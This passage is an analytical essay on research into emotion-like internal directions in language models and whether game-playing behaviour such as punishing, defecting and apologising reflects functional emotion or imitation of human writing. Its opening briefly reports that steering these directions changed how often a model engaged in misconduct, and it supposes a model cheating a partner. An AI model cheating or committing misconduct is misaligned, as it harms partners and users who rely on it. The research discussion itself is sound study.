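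Altering the directions also changed how often the model engaged in some kinds of misconduct. The study's summary of its main findings reports effects on preferences and misconduct but none on cooperation between agents. If altering a direction for guilt changes what a model writes, that is not yet evidence that the model will give up points to make amends.

The study also found that the directions follow whichever emotion is relevant at a particular point in the text, which may belong to the user or to a fictional character. Unlike human emotions, they do not hold a lasting state for the assistant, though the model can recover such a state by looking back at earlier text. This difference matters for cooperation. If Claude cheats a partner and later makes amends, it may do so because the exchange is still in its context, and a copy that starts without that record would have no basis for guilt.

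None of this shows that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues stress. They add that the mechanism behind these functional emotions may differ greatly from the one in a human brain.

### Are the models repeating what people write?

Training that could give a model something like guilt could also teach it only to write what guilty people write. In human writing, people who have cheated apologise, and people who see injustice demand punishment. A model that continues such text plausibly will do the same.

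Liu and colleagues argue that their experiment rules out imitation, because asking the models for an emotional rating changed how often they punished. But imitation predicts that result too. If angry statements usually come before punishment in a model's training text, a model that has just produced an angry rating should be more likely to punish.

The models' familiarity with the games adds to the problem. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* disguises the prisoner's dilemma as a choice between a green and a blue investment project, but both Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 described their own moves as tit-for-tat. They had evidently recognised the kind of game, so they could draw on decades of published advice about how to play it. The apology study's prompts named the prisoner's dilemma.

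Some results do not fit the idea that the models simply copy human behaviour. People give more weight to the cost of punishment than the models did, and GPT-5.2 defected in every last round, more consistently than people did in the same game. But people's writing differs from their conduct. Condemning an unfair split is easier than paying to punish it, so a model trained on the condemnations could well end up stricter than the people who wrote them.

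A language model also loses nothing of value when it gives up points. People in the human version of the reputation experiment could win money in a lottery. The models received the same instructions but could not win anything. These experiments therefore show only whether a model will choose an option described as a sacrifice, which is easier than giving up something its training has led it to pursue.

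Imitation and functional emotion can both be present, however. Imitation explains where a pattern came from, and the steering experiments examine how it works now. People also learn partly from others when to apologise and what to resent, and we still think their guilt affects them. Sofroniew and colleagues showed that changing a learned emotion concept changes a model's choices, which memorised phrases would not explain.

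In a more direct test, researchers would have a model play a game that it is unlikely to recognise and strengthen its direction for guilt just after it has exploited a partner. They would then measure whether it makes amends when that lowers its score. Random directions of the same size would have to produce a smaller effect. Lin and colleagues used suitable games and the random control but did not test guilt, although Sofroniew and colleagues had already located a direction for it in Claude Sonnet 4.5.
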